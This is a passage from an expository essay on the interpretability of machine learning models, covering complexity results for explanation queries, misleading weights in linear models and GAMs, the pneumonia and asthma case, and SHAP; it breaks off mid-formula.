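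Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use these classes to compare types of model. They define four queries about a model with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output:

- Minimum change: can changing at most k inputs of a given case change the output?
- Minimum sufficient reason: does the output for a given case have a sufficient reason with at most k input values?
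- Checking a reason: is a given set of input values a sufficient reason?
- Counting completions: if some inputs have fixed values, how many combinations of the others lead to a yes?

An applicant who has been refused a loan might use the first query to find out what to change, and the second to find out why. The fourth query gives the probability of approval for people who share certain features, assuming all combinations of the other features are equally common. For a given query, one type of model counts as more interpretable than another if the query belongs to an easier complexity class for that type.

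| Query | Tree-like diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | In P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Solvable in polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The tree-like diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and no path tests the same input twice. The one hardness result in their column holds even for ordinary decision trees. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems in which a "no" is easy to check. For example, one combination of values for the remaining inputs that changes the output proves that a supposed reason isn't sufficient. Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than both, because a solver has to find a set of values and also establish that no combination of the remaining inputs changes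 the output.

Neural networks are never easier to explain than trees or linear models in this table, which agrees with the usual ranking. But neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. Finding the smallest reason is easy for a linear model and counting completions is hard, while the opposite is true for a tree. These results are a mathematical counterpart to Räz's suggestion that the two types are clear in different ways.

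### A loan decision worked out by ranking

A small example shows why linear models do well on the first three queries. Suppose a lender adds the weights of the conditions that are true of an applicant and approves the loan if the total is at least 3. The applicant below has a total of 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. The last column shows how much each answer supports approval, compared with the opposite answer.

| Input | Weight | This applicant | Support for approval |
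|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | −5 | No | 5 |
| Has a steady job | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Owns a home | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Applied for another loan recently | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| Has savings | 2 | No | −2 |

The computer finds the minimum change by starting at the top of the ranking. A missed payment would lower the total by 5, from 6 to 1, and the lender would refuse the loan, so one change is enough. If it weren't, the computer would change the job as well, and so on down the list. No other selection of the same number of inputs could lower the total further, so the computer never has to try different combinations.

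The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. If we fix only the top answer, no missed payments, and give the other inputs their worst values (no job, no home, no savings and a recent application), the total is −1, so that answer is not sufficient by itself. If we also fix the job, the worst total is 4 − 1 = 3, which is just enough. "No missed payments and a steady job" therefore guarantees approval, and no single answer does.

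The ranking does not help count how many combinations of inputs lead to approval. If an applicant has missed no payments, the other four inputs have 16 combinations, and checking each one shows that 11 lead to approval. With 100 free inputs, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known method gets an exact count quickly for every possible set of weights. Counting is easy with a tree because each combination reaches exactly one leaf. A leaf that lies behind three different questions covers exactly one eighth of all combinations, so a computer only has to add up the shares of the leaves that lead to approval.

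This difference between trees and linear models has little practical importance for many real scorecards, including an index card with one-point weights like Rudin's. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is manageable for a linear model if its weights are small whole numbers. The computer can take the inputs one by one and tally how many combinations reach each total, and in the lender's model the totals range only from −6 to 9. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can quickly get a close approximation to the count for any linear model, which is not true of neural networks under standard assumptions.

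Even when a smallest reason is easy to find, there may be many others of the same size. Suppose an alarm sounds if at least ten of twenty signs are present, and all twenty are present. Any ten of the signs are a sufficient reason, and none of the ten is redundant, so there are 184,756 different reasons of the same length. All of them are true, and there is no mathematical basis for showing a user one instead of another.

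### Smallest reasons and irreducible ones

Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees, as the table shows, but Izza and colleagues can shorten redundant paths in a fraction of a second because they look for an irreducible reason instead. Nothing can be dropped from an irreducible reason, but it need not be the smallest one.

Suppose the output is yes if x1 is present, or if all of x2 to x100 are. A decision tree might test x2, x3 and so on in turn, and test x1 as soon as one of them is absent. If all 100 inputs are present, the path has 99 conditions and doesn't include x1. The path is irreducible, because if any of its conditions were dropped, the output could be no. But the presence of x1 is also a sufficient reason on its own. The remedy would leave the path unchanged, since x1 isn't on it.

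Letting the algorithm use all 100 inputs wouldn't guarantee a better result. If it dropped x1 first, the other 99 would still be sufficient, but it couldn't drop any more. In this example, trying each input by itself would find the short reason. If the smallest reason had ten inputs, though, there would be about 17 trillion sets of ten to try, and the NP-completeness result means that no known shortcut works for every tree.

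Izza and colleagues deliberately exclude reasons that use inputs from outside the path, arguing that such reasons offer little insight into the cases that follow it. This suits a developer who wants to know what the tree does, but it is less useful to a rejected applicant, who wants to know what was enough for the rejection and doesn't care about the order in which the tree tested the inputs. For the applicant, the tree can be worse than a linear model, even though every step of the path is easy to follow.

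### Whether fewer layers make a network easier to explain

The table groups neural networks into one class, regardless of depth. Barceló and colleagues point out that all their hardness results already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the hardness does not require deep networks.

The alarm network's hidden unit is enough to show how this can happen. In a museum example, each input represents a junction where corridors meet, and equals 1 if a guard stands there and 0 if not. For a corridor between junctions u and v, the unit max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v) equals 1 if neither end has a guard, and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per corridor can output "secure" if the units add up to less than 0.5 and "not secure" otherwise.

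With no guards, the output is "not secure", and the minimum change is the smallest number of guards needed to cover every corridor. Finding that number is the vertex cover problem, an NP-complete problem that Barceló and colleagues also use in their proof. A fast method for answering the minimum-change query in networks like this one could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

The museum network has one hidden layer, so it is shallow even by network theory's strict definition. In Lipton's terms it is decomposable, since every hidden unit means "this corridor is unguarded", and if the museum is small, it is also simulatable. Finding the smallest change in a large museum is still hard, because corridors share junctions and a guard at one junction affects several units at once.

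Barceló and colleagues had to use a finer tool to find any effect of depth. Parameterized complexity treats the number of changes, k, as a separate quantity that is usually small. Vertex cover is easier when k, here the number of guards, is small, because an algorithm can solve it in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the map. With ten guards, 2^k is about a thousand, however large the museum is. For other NP-complete problems, such as finding k people in a social network who all know one another, researchers believe no algorithm separates k from the size in this way.

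Barceló and colleagues use a hierarchy of these harder problems in which level t corresponds roughly to circuits of depth t whose gates output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. They prove that the minimum-change query for networks with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7.

Because the gap between these bounds is wide, the theorem can separate two networks only if their depths differ greatly. With t = 1, a network with 6 layers is no harder than level 10. The deeper network must then be at least as hard as level 11, which the theorem guarantees only for 3 × 11 + 3 = 36 layers. In general, the shallower network has 3t + 3 layers and the deeper one has 9t + 27.

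The result assumes that every level of the hierarchy is harder than the one below, which nobody has proved. It covers only networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of units, and only the minimum-change query. The layer counts include the output layer, so the smallest comparison is between 5 hidden layers and 35. Network theorists would call neither of those shallow, and the theorem doesn't establish that a network with two hidden layers is harder to explain than a network with one. The result supports the view that much deeper networks can be harder to explain, but not the claim that a network is transparent because it has few layers.

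### Explaining a whole model, an ensemble or a GAM

The queries so far concern the output for one case or for cases that share some values. A regulator may want to know something about the whole model, such as which inputs can ever affect its decisions. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values determine the output in every case. Only one such set is irreducible, whereas a single decision can have thousands of reasons. This set consists of exactly those inputs that change the output in at least one case.

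An input to a linear model can have a nonzero weight and still never affect a decision, so a reader can't find the inputs that matter just by looking for nonzero weights. Suppose four inputs have weights 4, 6, 8 and 1, and the lender approves a loan if the total is at least 10. The first three inputs can only produce totals of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 or 18. The largest total below 10 is 8, and adding 1 only raises it to 9, so the fourth input can never turn a refusal into an approval.

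When the weights and the cut-off are whole numbers, an input with weight 1 matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly one less than the cut-off. Deciding whether such a combination exists is another NP-complete problem, called subset sum. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest global sufficient reason is coNP-complete for linear models, although the local version is in P.

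Trees show the reverse pattern. Finding the smallest reason for one decision is NP-complete, but finding the inputs that matter to the whole tree takes polynomial time. To test an input, a computer can compare every pair of leaves with different outputs and check whether their paths conflict on that input alone. Bassan and colleagues find that the global version is also easier than the local one for neural networks.

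This limits what the loan officer in the earlier example can learn from the sign of the weight on debt. The sign gives the direction of debt's effect, but the cut-off may make it hard to establish whether debt ever decides a case. If the model reports a risk instead of a decision, every input with a non-zero weight changes the result, so the officer can tell immediately from the weight whether debt has an effect.

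Combining linear models makes them harder to explain. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues reported that explaining an ensemble is intractable even when it consists of just two linear models. To see how two could be enough, suppose one model outputs yes when a weighted total is at least 1,000, the other outputs yes when the same total is at most 1,000, and the ensemble outputs yes only when both do. The ensemble then outputs yes only when the total is exactly 1,000, and deciding whether any input can produce that total is the subset sum problem again. To check whether either model alone can output yes, we only need to give each input its most favourable value and compute the total.

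Two decision trees don't cause this trouble, because a computer can check every pair of leaves, one from each tree. Two trees with eight leaves each have at most 64 combinations, but 300 such trees could have as many as 8³⁰⁰. The number of models therefore matters much more in an ensemble of trees than in an ensemble of linear models, and a single label for all ensembles doesn't reflect this difference.

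Bassan and colleagues found in 2025 that the difficulty of explaining a GAM depends on what values the inputs can take, what type of model produces each curve, and whether the GAM classifies cases or predicts a number.

If every input to a GAM is a yes/no answer, each curve has only two points, so the GAM is a linear model and all the results for linear models apply to it. If the inputs are continuous, checking a reason means finding the least favourable point on the curve of every input that isn't fixed. If a curve has a few hundred steps, a computer can do this by trying each one. It may be much harder if a deep network produces the curve, because the curve can then have an enormous number of straight pieces.

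Whether a GAM predicts a number or a yes or no matters for the same reason as the lender's cut-off. Consider the model's average output over all combinations of its inputs. If the output is a number, the average is the sum of the averages of the individual curves. If the output is a yes or no, the average is the proportion of combinations that lead to a yes, and finding it means counting those combinations. The two models can have identical curves, so a person could not see this difference by looking at them.

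### Computing time and human understanding

One objection to this approach is that worst-case computing time does not measure human understanding. A problem in P can still be too much work for a person. A computer can check a reason against a tree with a million leaves in a moment, but someone with a pencil would need weeks. A query that is hard for a class of models can also be easy for a small member of that class, because hardness describes how worst-case computing time grows as the models get larger. All four queries are hard for the class that includes the alarm network, but anybody can answer them for the alarm network itself.

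Barceló and colleagues largely accept this. They don't claim to have the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to human beings. They describe their work as a study of whether a formal notion agrees with popular beliefs about which models are clear. They also admit that the ranking depends on the choice of queries, and that worst-case analysis should be replaced by an analysis of what makes models hard to interpret in practice.

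This defence is modest and reasonable, though the results agree only partly with popular belief, because those on counting and on the smallest reasons in trees don't fit it. The hardness results seem more informative about people than the easiness results. If no algorithm can reliably find the smallest reason for a tree's decision, a person reading a large tree can't be expected to find it either, however clear the individual questions are. An efficient algorithm shows that a computer could supply the answer, but only experiments can show whether a person would understand it.

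Measuring time relative to the size of the model is also a problem, because the same rule can have very different sizes in different models. The rule that outputs yes if an odd number of twenty signs is present needs 1,048,575 questions as a tree. A tree-like diagram whose branches can rejoin needs only 39, because after each sign it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. A neural network with one hidden layer needs 20 hidden units and 441 parameters. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree may therefore take far longer than one that is slow relative to the size of the network.

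Someone who knows the rule doesn't need an algorithm for any of these forms. The minimum change is always one sign, the only sufficient reason is the full set of twenty, and exactly half of all combinations give a yes. But a reader who had only the tree or only the 441 parameters would first have to discover the rule, and none of the four queries measures how hard that is.

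## Statistical analysis of what weights and curves show

A loan officer may read a linear model to find out how it scores applicants, or to find out which applicants tend to default. The weights show exactly how the model scores applicants, but to learn about the applicants themselves, the officer also has to know something about the data behind the model. People often take a large weight as a sign that an input is closely related to the outcome, or that changing the input would change the outcome. The proofs about sufficient reasons don't justify either conclusion, because they concern only the function a model computes.

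### A large weight on an unrelated input

Suppose we want to predict a quantity s from two measurements, x1 = s + n and x2 = n, where n is noise independent of s. Since x1 − x2 = s, the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1 and makes no errors. As *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out, a reader who takes the weights as a measure of importance would conclude that both inputs contribute equally, although x2 contains only noise.

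If s and n can each be 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases.

| s | n | x1 = s + n | x2 = n | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing x2 alone doesn't help predict s, because each value of x2 occurs once with s = 1 and once with s = −1. But when x1 = 0, s could be either value, and x2 determines which. x2 is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, an input that improves the prediction without being related to the outcome itself. Both linear models and decision trees can use it. A tree can stop when x1 is 2 or −2, but it has to check x2 when x1 is 0.

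The suppressor's weight can even be the larger of the two. If an instrument records the noise in units ten times as large, so that x2 = n/10, the best weights are 1 and −10. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, give a similar example, in which a weight of 0.3 on a tumour's size in square millimetres becomes 30 when the size is in square centimetres. They count this against the claim that linear models are interpretable. This seems a weak objection, since both weights describe the same effect and readers only have to keep the units in mind. Modellers can also rescale the inputs to have the same spread, but this doesn't help with suppressors. If n varies ten times as much as s, the rescaled weights in the first example are 10.05 and −10.

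Blood pressure may provide a realistic example. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A 40-year-old with a reading of 140 is 20 above normal and has the disease, but an 80-year-old with the same reading is healthy. The best linear model subtracts half a point from the reading for every year of age. A reader might conclude that aging protects against the disease, when it has no effect.

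This problem came up in brain imaging, where researchers wanted to use the weights of linear models to find which parts of the brain were involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues discussed which methods allow such conclusions in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates when deciding where to remove brain tissue. The weights could mislead the surgeon, because a sensor can have a large weight merely because it helps cancel noise in another sensor.

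The 2026 paper extends the argument to glass-box models in general, including GAMs and sparse models. Methods such as SHAP and LIME also assign importance to suppressors, and for linear models some post hoc methods return the weights themselves. Haufe and colleagues conclude that simple models and post hoc attribution share a fundamental limitation, because the usual way of interpreting either assumes that the inputs are statistically independent. They acknowledge that a sparse model leaves fewer inputs to investigate, but any of those could still be a suppressor.

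Their argument depends on defining importance so that a method should call an input important only if that input by itself is statistically associated with the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively proposes the same definition. By this standard, age is unimportant in the blood pressure example. Yet a doctor who knows a patient's blood pressure should also ask about age, and Haufe and colleagues note that a model without the suppressor predicts less well. The negative weight on age correctly reflects that, among people with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less likely to have the disease. So *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) seems to go too far in claiming that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. The examples show instead that the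 common habit of reading each weight without considering the other inputs is mistaken.

The 2014 paper's remedy, called Pattern, relates the model's output to each input separately. In the first example, when the output rises by one unit, x1 rises by one unit on average and the average of x2 doesn't change, so Pattern gives the two inputs values of 1 and 0. But the calculation needs the data as well as the weights, so a reader who has only the model can't tell whether x2 is a suppressor or a second source of information about s.

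### Correlated inputs and weights that change sign

A weight's meaning also depends on which other inputs the modeller included. In Lipton's example, the sign of the weight on flu vaccination can depend on whether the model includes age. A simple calculation with invented figures can show how this happens.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people have had the vaccine, but 200 of 1,000 young people have. Among the old, 16% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 1% and 5%. Overall, 13% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 8% of unvaccinated people, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model whose only input is vaccination therefore gives vaccination a weight of +5 percentage points. If we add old age as an input, the weight on vaccination becomes −4 and the weight on old age is +15.

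Both models are fully readable, and both weights correctly summarize the same 2,000 people. Only the second weight is useful to someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, and it could also be wrong, since adding immune deficiency, which Lipton also mentions, could change it again. Nothing in the first model indicates that an input is missing.

When two inputs are nearly identical, the data may hardly determine their individual weights. Suppose a lender has each applicant's income from a tax return and from bank statements, and the two figures almost always agree. If income deserves a total weight of 3, then weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 10 and −7 give almost the same predictions. The few applicants whose figures disagree determine which pair fits best. If that pair is 10 and −7, a reader would see a large penalty for high income on bank statements, but the penalty is an accident of those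 few cases.

### Which inputs the lasso keeps

Modellers often use the lasso to deal with this problem and shorten the model. It adds a penalty to the training error proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which makes many weights exactly zero. In the income example, the penalty rules out weights of 10 and −7, whose absolute values add up to 17. But it doesn't distinguish between 3 and 0, 0 and 3, and 1.5 each, which all add up to 3. Small differences in fit decide between them, and a new sample of applicants can easily reverse the choice.

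Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, warn economists that the lasso can select different inputs when fitted to different samples of the same data, even though the resulting models predict about equally well. Statisticians call the set of all models in a given class that predict about equally well a Rashomon set. The lasso can reliably identify the inputs that matter only if the other inputs can't be closely reconstructed from them, which is often untrue of data about people.

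A lender with a five-input lasso model can therefore work out any score in under a minute, but can't conclude that the other 495 inputs have no bearing on default. As Huber and colleagues point out, the lasso may even have dropped a cause and kept an input that is merely correlated with it. Penalising the squares of the weights instead gives more stable results, since the penalty is 4.5 for an even split and 9 for putting all the weight on one input. But this method keeps all the inputs, so the modeller loses the short model that made the lasso attractive.

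### Fitting and reading a GAM

A GAM can follow a curved relationship, so its readers have shapes to interpret as well as signs and sizes. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write the model as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is the curve for one input. For a yes/no outcome, g turns a probability into log odds, the scale on which a logistic model adds up its terms.

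The traditional way to fit the curves is with splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simple pieces. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, instead builds each curve from many small decision trees. All the curves start flat. The algorithm takes the first input, fits a small tree that uses only this input to the model's current errors, and adds a fraction of the result to the first curve. It then does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, and repeats the whole cycle many times. The computer can store each finished curve as a lookup table.

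The algorithm can then search the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that have a joint effect. Each selected pair gets its own term, which a reader can view as a heat map. Caruana and colleagues call a GAM with such terms a GA2M. The whole procedure runs on many subsamples of the data, and the published curves are averages over these runs. The spread between runs provides rough error bars.

The software shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjusts the constant to compensate. A value above zero then means more risk than average. In the pneumonia model described below, the age curve is −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If the baseline risk is 10%, or −2.197 in log odds, those values alone would change it to about 7.8% and 13.6%.

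*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* says that taking inputs in turn reduces the effects of correlation. It does prevent extreme results like 10 and −7, because training alternates between two similar inputs to correct the same errors, which splits the effect between them. But each curve is then only about half as tall as it would be without the other input, so someone who ranks inputs by curve height may underestimate both.

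In an example from the same paper, sex ranked fourth in importance among the inputs to an EBM that predicted whether people earned over $50,000, with an average effect of 0.44. After the researchers chose new training settings that also penalised differences between the sexes in predicted high incomes, sex fell to tenth, with an average effect of 0.14. The model's ability to rank people by income hardly changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the model relied less on sex. The sex curve did have less effect, but the dataset also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so this doesn't establish that the model as a whole uses less information about sex.

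### Effects that can move between curves

In a linear model, correlation between features makes the size and sign of a weight uncertain. In a GAM, it can also make the shape of a curve uncertain, a problem called concurvity. Suppose an insurer's data include drivers' ages and years of experience, and everyone got a licence at 18, so experience is always age minus 18. If accidents are most common among the youngest and oldest drivers, the model could have a U-shaped curve for age and a flat one for experience, or the other way round. We could add any shape to one curve and subtract the matching shape from the other without changing the predictions for these drivers. In real data, some people get a licence later, and those few people determine which curves fit best.

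Pair terms cause a further difficulty, even when the inputs are uncorrelated. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that effects can be moved between the single curves and the pair terms without changing the predictions. Suppose a model adds 4 points of risk for patients who have both of two diseases and none for anyone else. Here are three ways to write it.

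| Version | Constant | First disease | Second disease | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No effect | No effect | +4 for patients with both |
| B | 0 | +4 if present | +4 if present | −4 for patients with at least one |
| C | 1 | +1 if present, −1 if absent | +1 if present, −1 if absent | +1 for patients with both or neither, −1 for patients with exactly one |

A patient with only the first disease gets 0 in version A, 4 − 4 = 0 in version B, and 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 in version C. The versions agree on the other patients too. But a reader who looked only at the disease columns would conclude from version A that neither disease matters by itself, and from version B that each is dangerous. The pair term is harmful in version A and protective in version B.

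Shifting each term to an average of zero doesn't solve the problem, because version A would still have no effect for either disease alone. Lengerich and colleagues, who include Caruana, propose a stricter rule that they call purification. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of a pair term into the curve for the corresponding input, until every row and column averages zero. If all four combinations of diseases are equally common, it turns both version A and version B into version C. The pair term is then as small as possible and contains only what the single curves can't express.

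Purification gives every model a standard form, but that form depends on the patient population. If the diseases occur independently, the purified curve for the first disease rises by 2 points when half of all patients have the second, but by 0.4 when 10% do. If another hospital adopted the model and purified it on its own patients, identical patients would still get identical predictions, but the curves could look quite different.

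The effect is noticeable in real models. In a model of California house prices trained by Lengerich and colleagues, the unpurified term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error. In models of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve of a GA2M but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

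They also trained models to imitate the COMPAS risk scores. Two programs that both produce GAMs without pair terms disagreed on the sign of many inputs' effects. An auditor checking whether one of these inputs raised the COMPAS score could therefore have got either answer, depending on the software, even though anyone can read both models.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for glass-box models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the best network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived.)

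The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had kept earlier patients alive.

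The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they didn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained a GA2M on 9,847 of them, using 46 inputs and 10 pair terms. On the remaining patients, its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk, as did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same cause. According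 to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had known about those patterns because the rule-learning program had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease in the 1990s.

The curves for lung disease and chest pain seem to be the study's strongest evidence for readable models, because they let the researchers notice possible problems that nobody had thought to test for. With asthma, by contrast, anyone who already suspected a problem could have tested a neural network by changing the asthma input and watching the prediction.

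An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the curve averages zero, deleting it leaves the average risk score unchanged. But an editor can't get the correct value from the model. To learn how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics without intensive care, researchers would have to withhold that care from some of them, which would be unethical. An edit may also be incomplete, because the curves for two other inputs, chronic lung disease and wheezing, may include part of the asthma effect.

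The curves didn't explain the pattern either. The model had no input for the care a patient received, so doctors had to supply the explanation from their own knowledge. Other curves reflected how hospitals kept records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 because no patients had a recorded rate in that range, so it isn't evidence that those rates are equally safe. The records gave a rate of 0 for anyone whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured, which was 91% of patients. The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that a change in how doctors treat the very old might explain the second, but they acknowledge that either could be an artefact.

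The weight in the suppressor example gives a misleading impression of the data, while the asthma curve describes the data correctly. Whether the curve is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths among patients receiving the usual care. The same model needs repair if it is used to decide who gets that care. Lipton treats the case as a problem of transfer, because using the model would change the treatment that made its predictions true.

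### Straight lines and curved data

A model can also mislead because its form doesn't fit the data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, took health records from an American survey and replaced the recorded deaths with an artificial risk that depended only on age and body mass index (BMI). They created eleven versions of this risk. The effect of age was always linear, while the effect of BMI ranged from linear to a U-shape with the lowest risk at average BMI. They trained a lasso-penalized logistic model and an ensemble of boosted trees on each version.

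As the U-shape became stronger, the logistic model gave increasing weight to inputs that had no effect on the risk, while the tree ensemble used only age and BMI throughout. The logistic model did this because a straight line can't represent a U-shape, but other inputs can stand in for it. For instance, if the records noted who had seen a dietitian, and mostly very thin and very heavy people had, a linear model could use that input to raise the predicted risk at both ends. Using these other inputs made the logistic model slightly more accurate.

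Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the trees are more interpretable than the linear model. They evidently mean that the trees show more accurately where the risk came from, since nobody could work through up to 1,000 trees by hand. Their result is limited evidence against glass-box models, because the artificial risk was a logistic function of one curve for age plus one for BMI, and a GAM could have represented that exactly. A GAM without pair terms would presumably have trouble similar to the linear model's if the effect of BMI depended on age.

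When a model's form is wrong, its weights depend partly on who is in the sample. Suppose an outcome is exactly x². If the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line has a slope of 1. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the slope is 3. Two hospitals whose patients fall in different ranges would get different weights from the same relationship.

A linear model can still be a good choice for prediction. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, compare a flexible model that learns both a linear and a curved part with one that learns only the linear part. They assume that the linear part is the same everywhere while the curved part may change. If the curved part has only 40% of its original strength at a new hospital, the flexible model's error from the curved part is proportional to 0.6² = 0.36, and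 the linear model's is proportional to 0.4² = 0.16. The linear model is better whenever the curved part keeps less than half its original strength. Its weights could then describe the hospital that supplied the data poorly but still be the safer basis for predictions elsewhere.

### What a weight does establish

A defender of glass-box models can reply that these weights and curves describe the model accurately. In the suppressor example, raising x2 by 1 with x1 fixed lowers the output by 1. The asthma curve correctly showed that the model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. The curves for chronic lung disease and chest pain also showed lower predicted risk, which alerted Caruana and colleagues to possible further problems. LIME would have given them only an approximation of the model's behavior.

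This reply is right, and it is enough for a borrower who wants to contest a refusal or an engineer who needs to know which term to change, because neither has to know what causes default.

A model's weights are less helpful to an auditor checking for discrimination, because a weight by itself can't show whether the model is treating people unfairly or correcting an unfair test. Suppose a hiring test gives one group 5 extra points for reasons that have nothing to do with ability, and the best linear model subtracts 5 points from members of that group. The auditor would see a penalty for group membership and might ask the employer to remove it, but the model would then favour that group by 5 points. Whether the law permits the correction is a separate question.

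Reading one curve at a time assumes that the other inputs stay the same, which may never happen. Caruana and colleagues built a second GA2M, with over 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever, in the last year, in the last six months and in the last three months. Another stay would increase all four counts at once, so no single curve shows its full effect on the patient's risk score. A reader has to add up the changes on all four curves and in any pair terms that involve these counts. The model contains everything needed for that calculation, but the reader has to know that the four inputs count the same stays.

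## Benchmark tests of explaining a black box against replacing it

Caruana and colleagues could read and edit the asthma term because they had trained a GAM. With a neural network, they would have needed a post hoc method such as LIME or SHAP to find the same pattern. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use glass boxes instead of explaining black boxes. She says a perfect surrogate would make the black box unnecessary, while an imperfect one is wrong in some cases and readers can't tell which. She adds that an equally accurate glass box often exists, so there is usually no reason to accept these errors.

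Researchers can test the claim about errors by running post hoc methods on models they already understand, and the claim about accuracy by training glass boxes and black boxes on the same data.

### Incomplete explanations and wrong ones

Rudin seems right that a perfect surrogate makes the original model unnecessary. Anyone who worked out that the 441-parameter network described earlier outputs yes when an odd number of signs is present could discard the network and count the signs instead.

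But some explanations answer one question and don't try to reproduce the model. The lender's five-weight model approves every applicant who has no missed payments and a steady job. That rule leaves out most of the model, and the lender couldn't use it to process applications, but it has no exceptions. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being wrong anywhere, and Rudin's argument doesn't allow for this.

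One of Rudin's own examples shows how useful an incomplete explanation can be. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. She points out that a judge could see the omission if the model were transparent. An accurate list of the inputs would be enough for that, even if the formula stayed secret.

Other explanations are accurate but too incomplete to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Both may correctly show where the network found its evidence, but a reader can't tell from them why it chose one label over the other.

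An explanation fails more seriously when it reproduces a model's outputs from different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern. She proposes calling such explanatory models "summaries of predictions". That name is better because a summary can show that scores differ between groups, which a regulator may well need to know, without showing which inputs the original model uses.

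### What SHAP returns for a linear model

To decide whether an explanation is wrong, we need to know the right one. For a linear model, a natural answer is that each input contributes its weight times its value. SHAP gives a different number for an input's contribution. It considers the inputs in every possible order, records how much the model's expected output changes when that input's value becomes known, and averages these changes.

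Suppose an input has a weight of 2 and an average of 3, and its value in the present case is 5. Before anyone knows the value, the expected contribution is 2 × 3 = 6. Afterwards it is 2 × 5 = 10. If the inputs are independent, the change is 4 wherever the input comes in the order, so the SHAP score is 4. The general formula, which Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, take from the original work on SHAP, is

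score = weight × (value − average value)

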